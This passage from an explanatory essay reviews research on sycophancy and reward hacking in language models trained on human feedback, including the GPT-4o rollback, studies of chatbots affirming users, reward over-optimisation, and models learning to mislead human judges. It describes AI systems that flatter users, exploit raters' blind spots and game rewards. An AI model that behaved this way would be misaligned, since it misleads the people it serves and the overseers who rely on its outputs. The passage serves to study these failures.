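Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake. They made the endorsements as strong as they could by sampling 4,096 and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The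 workers hadn't written the prompts and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came more from not knowing the answer than from wanting flattery.

### When agreement is the right answer

A count of how often raters prefer agreement includes many cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases from the rest in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was sound and how much each answer agreed with it. In tests, its judgments matched those of humans about 92% of the time.

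The table gives two measures of the raters' preference. The first is how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair than the less agreeable one. The second, calculated from the paper's counts, is how often raters chose the answer that agreed when it shouldn't have, among pairs in which exactly one answer did so. The last column shows the result of the tutor's formula with this second figure in place of 62%.

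| Dataset | Lean towards the more agreeable answer | Raters chose the wrongly agreeing answer | Tutor's agreement at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers acting as users) | 10.6 points | 58% | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors comparing chatbots) | 8.6 points | 55% | 50% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 1.5 points | 50% | 31% |

So 62% is somewhat high for an average preference, and in one dataset the bias nearly vanishes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims. In HH-RLHF, for example, the lean toward agreement was 14.5 points for sound factual claims.

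A model could become sycophantic even if no rater ever preferred a false answer. If most users in the data are right, raters will rightly reward agreement, and a reward model may learn that agreeing is good without learning to check the claim first. Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this route, because it assumes that the scores for one prompt can take any value, whatever the reward model has learned from other prompts.

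The same data is weak evidence about people who rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. On false claims about moral or personal matters, these visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The conjecture predicts this pattern. But when a user with a false belief seemed open to correction, Chatbot Arena's visitors leaned slightly against agreement and HH-RLHF's raters leaned towards it. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so a proper test would need both kinds of rater to judge the same answers.

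### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on quiz questions from Sharma and colleagues' collection. Some prompts add a hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

In one experiment, a model wrote 128 answers to each prompt. It was instructed to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored every answer. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

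They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on prompts where it favoured correction. The second group was larger, so optimising against a reward learned from people reduced sycophancy on the larger share of prompts.

This supports the theory, although the test was fairly easy to pass. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so a surprising result was possible only if its scores for the second model's answers followed a different pattern.

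The figure of 30 to 40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may also have produced a more encouraging style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring that style. In some of their prompts the user's guess is correct, so a good reward model should favour agreement. These prompts probably don't explain the result, because the rate was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts, which contain no guess.

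An average over many prompts can hide the effects of training. Suppose a tutor agrees with every false claim 30% of the time before training, and the reward is 0.5 higher for agreement than for correction on 35% of those claims and 0.5 lower on the rest. After training at β = 4, the tutor would agree 76% of the time on the first group and 5% on the second, but its overall rate would still be about 30%.

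This may help explain why studies of whole models give mixed results. Shapira and colleagues found that one model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model biased feedback on users' work more towards the users' own opinions of it, but made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. They also found that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

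Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the copies that developers had released from each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average in those four. After tuning on example answers alone, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from training on problems with checkable answers, which uses no human ratings.

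These results count heavily against the view that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. They fit better with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, which can only amplify or reduce the agreement that the base policy already shows. Raters may also have had an earlier influence that Yang and colleagues couldn't measure. Many of the example answers came from leading AI models, which had already been through preference training.

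The theory is also idealised, since it assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues prove that a strong enough bias still produces a reward gap when the reward model fits the raters imperfectly, but the guarantee is weak. If the preference probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by five points on average, the bias B has to exceed 0.56 for the guarantee to hold, and the tutor's is only 0.5. The theory also leaves out over-optimisation, in which a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates.

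### A penalty on agreement

If agreeing answers get too much reward, a developer can take some away. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to the trained policy that stops it from agreeing with a false claim more often than the base policy did. "Smallest" means closest, by KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The solution is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false claim:

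λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

For the tutor, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with the charming answers, λ is 0.86 at β = 2, even though corrections had the higher average reward. When the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training can keep reducing agreement.

The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers, so it changes only the balance between agreement and correction. Training can still teach the tutor to make its corrections clearer or kinder. But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. It doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base policy, which accounted for most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' models.

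Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all false claims. They haven't trained a model with either version.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already shown that something similar can work. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. With the ordinary reward, best-of-N made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion as N rose to 32, but with the penalty the feedback depended on it less.

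The method needs a detector that reliably recognises both that the claim is false and that the answer agrees with it. Suppose a student makes a true claim, the tutor's base policy agrees 90% of the time, and the reward is neutral. If the detector wrongly marks the claim as false, a penalty of 0.5 at β = 4 cuts agreement to 55%, so the tutor contradicts the student almost half the time even though the student is right.

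Agreement that the detector misses may be harder to notice. Instead of saying that muscle turns into fat, the tutor could praise the paragraph for explaining it so clearly. Suppose the base policy agrees openly 25% of the time and in this veiled way 5% of the time, and the detector catches only open agreement. At β = 4, with a penalty of 0.5, open agreement falls to 19% and veiled agreement rises to 28%. The developer measures an improvement, but the tutor's real rate of agreement has risen from 30% to 47%. Shapira and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation, and Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle.

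Detectors can also misclassify kindness as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) examined the automatic scorers from *ELEPHANT*, which count validation of the user's feelings towards sycophancy. Cold replies written to minimise those scores passed as non-sycophantic, but most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation. A tutor trained against such a detector might correct the claim about muscle but discourage the student from writing anything else.

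*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates two requirements. A model shouldn't change its answer because a user claims authority, but it should change its answer when the evidence in front of it changes. A model that ignores everything users tell it meets the first requirement but fails the second. If the student replies with a good source showing that the tutor was wrong, the tutor should agree.

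## Agreeable chatbots in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

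### A new source of reward

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written specification, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

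A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the writing tutor's main reward scores correcting a false claim 0.5 points above agreeing with it, while students' thumbs ratings favour agreement by 1.5 points. If thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the combined reward, correction still scores 0.3 points higher. At β = 4, a tutor that initially agreed 30% of the time ends up agreeing 11% of the time. If thumbs ratings make up three-tenths, agreement scores 0.1 points higher, and the same tutor ends up agreeing 39% of the time.

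Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that their feedback would produce more sycophancy than feedback from independent raters. The GPT-4o episode fits that conjecture but is a poor test of it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of each change's effect. The company said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

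### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the update's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and these users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before launch measured it.

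OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the testers' unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so a sycophantic model should do well on it. Choosing between versions this way also adds optimisation pressure, like best-of-N applied to whole models instead of answers.

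The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions had helped cause the problem, but they also helped expose it. People may like individual flattering answers but dislike constant flattery after a few days.

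OpenAI's first post blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. The second made more specific promises:

- to test for sycophancy before releasing a model
- to let problems of behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good
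- to let volunteers try some updates early
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also said it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known study of sycophancy in public chatbots is about personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

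The models answered 3,027 requests for advice that already had a reply from a columnist or a popular Reddit comment. An AI judge then marked whether each answer clearly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, clearly objected to it, or did neither. The researchers dropped the answers that did neither and calculated what share of the rest were affirming. For people this was 39%. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, so it was more than double the human rate. The headline 49% is probably also a gap in percentage points.

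Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had released an earlier version of the paper under the same title, with counts for each model. These make it possible to put the dropped answers back:

| Who gave the advice | Clearly affirms | Clearly objects | Neither | Affirming share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
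| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

Most answers took no clear side. Every model objected less often than people did (in at most 7% of answers, compared with 19%), but not every model approved more often. Mistral-7B approved slightly less often than people. Some of the "neither" answers may support the user by helping with a plan without questioning it, but the human checkers could not reliably tell those answers from neutral ones. The GPT-4o in this table dates from November 2024, so it is not the version that OpenAI withdrew.

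The second comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park after finding no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

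The human rate here is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. A model that flipped a coin would also have sided with half the writers, so we can't tell from the 51% alone whether a model favours the user or judges badly. *ELEPHANT*, one of the tests that Yang and colleagues ran, is better for telling these apart because it includes 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from both sides. A model that absolves both writers is clearly siding with whoever is asking.

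The third set contained 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47% of their clear answers, and the rate ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

Strangers on the internet may be harsher than a friend would be. Cheng and colleagues, replying to a letter about the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), accept that no single group of people is the perfect comparison, because users treat a chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant at once. They defend using strangers by arguing that people often see AI as a neutral outsider. Results were similar with judgments from paid online workers.

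### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, all of which the community had blamed on the writer. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table shows how the ratings of people who got the agreeable reply or chatbot differed from the others'.

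| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

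In the first experiment, making the chatbot sound less friendly had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Half the replies were warm and casual and half were neutral and machine-like, with the same content. Tone affected only one measure of trust, how moral the AI seemed, which agreement raised less when the reply was warm. People trusted replies labelled as AI less than those labelled as human, but the AI label didn't reduce the replies' influence.

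People also had trouble recognizing the chatbot's agreement as bias. In the live chats, 7% of people who used the agreeable chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the critical one.

These effects are differences between an approving chatbot and a condemning one. Cheng and colleagues instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So the agreeable chatbot may have made people more stubborn, the critical one may have made them more contrite, or both. The live chats were also designed to cover ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt they were right may have been right. The researchers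 measured intentions straight after a single conversation, so it is unknown whether anyone later apologised to a real friend.

### The feedback loop

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. If a company trains on such ratings, the model becomes more agreeable. People then return to it more often and leave more ratings of the same kind.

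The evidence is stronger for some steps of this loop than for others. The experiments support the first step, that people rate agreement highly. OpenAI's posts show that at least one company has used clicks from users in training and relied on users' approval to decide on a launch. But Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, and their evidence that people come back is only that participants said they would.

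The size of the effect is also uncertain, because participants never saw the kind of answer a good adviser would give, such as the writing tutor's balanced comment. People may strongly prefer approval to condemnation but only slightly prefer it to tactful criticism. The second preference matters more for training, because few chatbots would condemn their users by default.

### What else could cause it

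Cheng and colleagues write that training for user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. They were replying to a letter by Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), which more definitely calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". The *Science* experiments can't establish that training is the cause, because they tested finished models. To test that, researchers have to compare copies of one model from different stages of training, as Yang and colleagues did.

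One rival explanation is that models learn to defer by imitating human text. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 copies of open models multiple-choice questions, with or without a line such as "I think the answer is B". They measured separately how strongly a model favours its answer and how far the user's claim shifts it, which most tests combine. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 1 point of log-odds and a user's wrong guess shifts it by 1.5, so it switches. After further training, it might favour the right answer by 3 points and shift by 2, so it keeps its answer even though the guess now has more influence.

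Every base model, trained only to continue text, already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The habit is sensible to learn from human writing, where professors are more often right about their subject, but it also makes a model vulnerable to a confident user who is wrong.

The tendency to give up an answer when challenged, by contrast, came from later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every copy with later training dropped them more often. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would keep its firmly held answers more often.

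Obedience is another possible cause of sycophancy, since developers train assistants to do what users ask and some tests of sycophancy include orders such as "Correct yourself immediately". In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 copies of open models from different points along 30 training paths, each ending in a released model. They presented moral stories, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and measured how often the model abandoned it under pressure. In OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, an opposing opinion raised this rate by 24 percentage points before examples of instructions and answers entered the training data and by 59 points soon afterwards, still before post-training. In another model, Apertus, this effect grew when developers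 tuned the model on example answers.

On most of the paths, the models gave way before any preference training. Later stages raised the rate on some paths and lowered it on others, typically by about 11 points. But post-training largely determined which questions a model gave way on, and models built from the same base model gave way on different ones.

Base models yielded more in Huang and Cai's study than in Yao and colleagues' study. Different methods probably explain much of the gap, because a model may give up a verdict that researchers wrote for it more easily than a correct answer it produced itself.

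### When preference training does matter

The strongest recent evidence for blaming preference training comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it could answer and then challenged its answers. Yang and colleagues had run their three tests on the same model, with different results:

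| Test of OLMo 3 | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under escalating objections (Yang) | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion (Yang) | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Validates or protects the user when giving advice (Yang) | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Drops a correct answer after one short challenge (Blank) | – | 12% | 32% | about the same |

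Preference training barely changes the rate in the first three rows but more than doubles it in the last. Yang and colleagues made increasingly strong objections over four rounds, ending with citations, which may have led a model to change answers it would have kept after a single challenge. Whether preference training appears to cause sycophancy therefore depends partly on the test.

AI models wrote the answers in OLMo 3's preference data and no human raters chose between them, so raters who like agreement did not cause the rise in the last row. In half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. The large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 picked up this tendency even though the training data contained no examples of it. When Blank and colleagues trained only on those pairs,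 the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%.

They also found that the data did not reward agreement in general. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Preference training had passed on a habit that nobody had chosen and that was hard to find in any single example. In Tülu 3, whose preferred answers came from a mixture of models, preference training slightly reduced sycophancy.

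Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data by measuring how strongly each dataset activated an internal pattern they had linked to agreeing with users. The example answers activated it about as much as the preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. Still, in all three model families the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push somewhat towards agreement.

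Human approval is therefore one cause among several. Models can also learn deference from ordinary text, compliance from examples of helpful answers, and other habits from training data written by AI models. None of these studies tested training on clicks from a chatbot's own users, which OpenAI blamed for part of the GPT-4o failure, so they don't contradict its account. But they suggest that much of the problem would remain without those clicks. The older GPT-4o supports this, since it already objected to only 2% of users' plans.

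### Whether newer models are better

Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, so their results can't show how the chatbots of late 2026 behave. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, but neither of its posts includes a score to compare later models with.

The study directly compares two generations of models only once, and the results are mixed. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 took a clear position on a request for advice, both affirmed the user 91% of the time, but across all answers, GPT-5 clearly approved twice as often. On the statements about harmful actions, GPT-5 approved in 4% of all its answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 also objected less often, in 3% of answers compared with 7%, because it mostly avoided taking a position.

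Differences between companies were larger. Gemini 1.5 Flash objected to 27% of the harmful statements and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 19%, so a chatbot doesn't have to be as accommodating as GPT-4o was.

A company could also overcorrect for sycophancy, and most of these tests wouldn't detect it. Blank and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. The advice tests have a similar weakness. One user wrote that since they didn't have to do anything, they wouldn't. Gemini warned of a "slippery slope", while GPT-5 called it "a powerful realization". Cheng and colleagues list Gemini's reply as the non-sycophantic one, but a tired person planning a day off might reasonably find both unhelpful. To detect needless disagreement, a test must include users who are right and count arguing with them as a failure.

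## Answers that look better than they are

People can at least see the flattery in an answer, but training can also reward flaws they miss. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a real grasp and was presumably easier to find by chance. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

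Christiano and colleagues ran into the same limit with simulated robots. The official reward functions penalised large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters can't teach a robot to avoid torques they can't see in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty before comparing human feedback with those functions.

### How training selects for what raters miss

Suppose one in five of the writing tutor's comments misreads the essay. Most of these misreadings are clumsy and contradict the student's first paragraph. A few are polished and quote the student accurately, but respond to an argument the student never made. Raters who spot a misreading always pick an accurate comment instead, while those who miss it pick the misreading 70% of the time because it sounds more confident.

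| Comment | Base policy | Raters who spot the misreading | Chosen over a sound comment | Trained policy (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | – | – | 65% |
| Clumsy misreading | 15% | 60% | 28% | 0.3% |
| Polished misreading | 5% | 10% | 63% | 34% |

After training, the tutor misreads 35% of essays, up from 20%. The raters are as careful as before, but they now notice a misreading in fewer than 4% of comments, down from nearly 10%, so the tutor seems to them to have improved.

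### Length and confidence

Early research on chatbots found that raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, often relied on features that are easier to see than quality. The best known of these is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF depends to a surprising extent on making answers longer. They trained one reward model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the language model trained with it wrote long answers of lower quality.

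Confidence has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had people rate answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistencies. Assertiveness also influenced which errors people reported, so a developer can't avoid the bias just by asking raters to mark errors separately. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive was only preliminary.

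*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found in 2025 that the bias towards length persists in newer models than the ones in those studies. A developer can count words and correct for length, but it's much harder to correct for answers that sound more authoritative than they should.

### More reward, worse answers

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to predict peaks and then falls. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but a higher reward no longer means an answer is closer to what users want.

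Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised answers against the small models, and checked the results with the large one.

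The "true" reward, meaning the large model's score, followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward was

d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows very slowly with N. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25, and supposes that the predicted gain is simply d:

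| N | d | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with log d in place of the second d. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from the base policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

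Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for distance from the base policy stopped training earlier on the curve but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

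Simple random error in the reward can't explain why quality falls instead of levelling off, as Gao and colleagues point out. Suppose the predicted reward is true quality plus random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. The reward overstates the improvement, but answers with higher rewards are still better on average.

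One likely cause is that the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those the raters compared. If raters saw only tutor comments with one to five suggestions, and preferred those with more, the reward model could not learn from their choices that thirty suggestions are too many. Lambert mentions a stranger case, in which models repeat rare fragments of text that happen to raise the score.

Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that fit the policy directly to people's choices, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fit these methods too. Correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

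How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how many comparisons people have made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat answers as random draws whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that, whatever the method, the gain can't be much more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. (The exact bound also depends on how many of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt.) The logarithm appears because searching for the best of many draws has sharply diminishing returns. The best of 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the base policy can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation.

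By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the best achievable reward grew about as slowly as predicted. With their smallest reward models, a formula without the square root fit about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root formula.

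All these experiments use an AI model in place of human judgment, so they mostly measure the gap between predicted and actual approval. Raters can help close that gap. If the tutor starts giving thirty suggestions at a time, raters will dislike the new comments, and a new round of comparisons will correct the reward model. But more comparisons won't remove the polished misreadings, because raters prefer them.

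### A rising score is weak evidence

Developers who can't measure true quality may rely on two numbers: how often the reward model predicts held-out human choices, and how high the policy scores. Wu, whose swapped-answer experiment showed how easily people lose track of their choices, also tested what developers can learn from these numbers when the labels are wrong.

Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. The accuracy in the table is for the smaller model.

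| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between an answer's length and its score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model still predicted more than 61% of the original choices. As the labels became less informative, the scores depended more on length. In the last row, the labels are random and the scores are close together, which lowers the ordinary correlation between length and score. But the correlation between their rankings was 0.39, so a model trained on random labels still tended to rank longer answers higher.

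The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This is partly arithmetic, as with raters who click at random. If 90% of raters prefer one answer, reversing 16% of the labels cuts the gap from 2.2 points to 1.2, but the same answer still wins. The smaller gap doesn't affect best-of-N, and in training a developer can make up for it by raising β, so a halved gap doesn't mean half the useful information is lost.

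Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on random ones, and with 50% reversed the improvement was effectively zero. Yet every reward model's scores for its own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. This was bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising score shows that the search is finding answers the reward model scores higher, even if those scores don't track quality.

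In the most extreme case, accuracy had also fallen to chance, which would have warned the developer. The intermediate cases are more worrying, because a developer could easily miss an accuracy loss of one to three points. It also matters which labels are wrong. After Wu reversed the 30% of pairs closest in quality, the smaller reward model disagreed with the original one on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% furthest apart instead led to disagreement on 23%. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, though a confused rater would get only about half of them wrong, whereas Wu reversed them all.

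### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested directly whether training can make answers more misleading to real people, which none of the above shows. They chose two tasks with known correct answers, trained models on ordinary kinds of imperfect reward, and had people judge the models' work from before and after training.

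In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were seeing.

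The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences in Chatbot Arena. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the official set.

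| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | All judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

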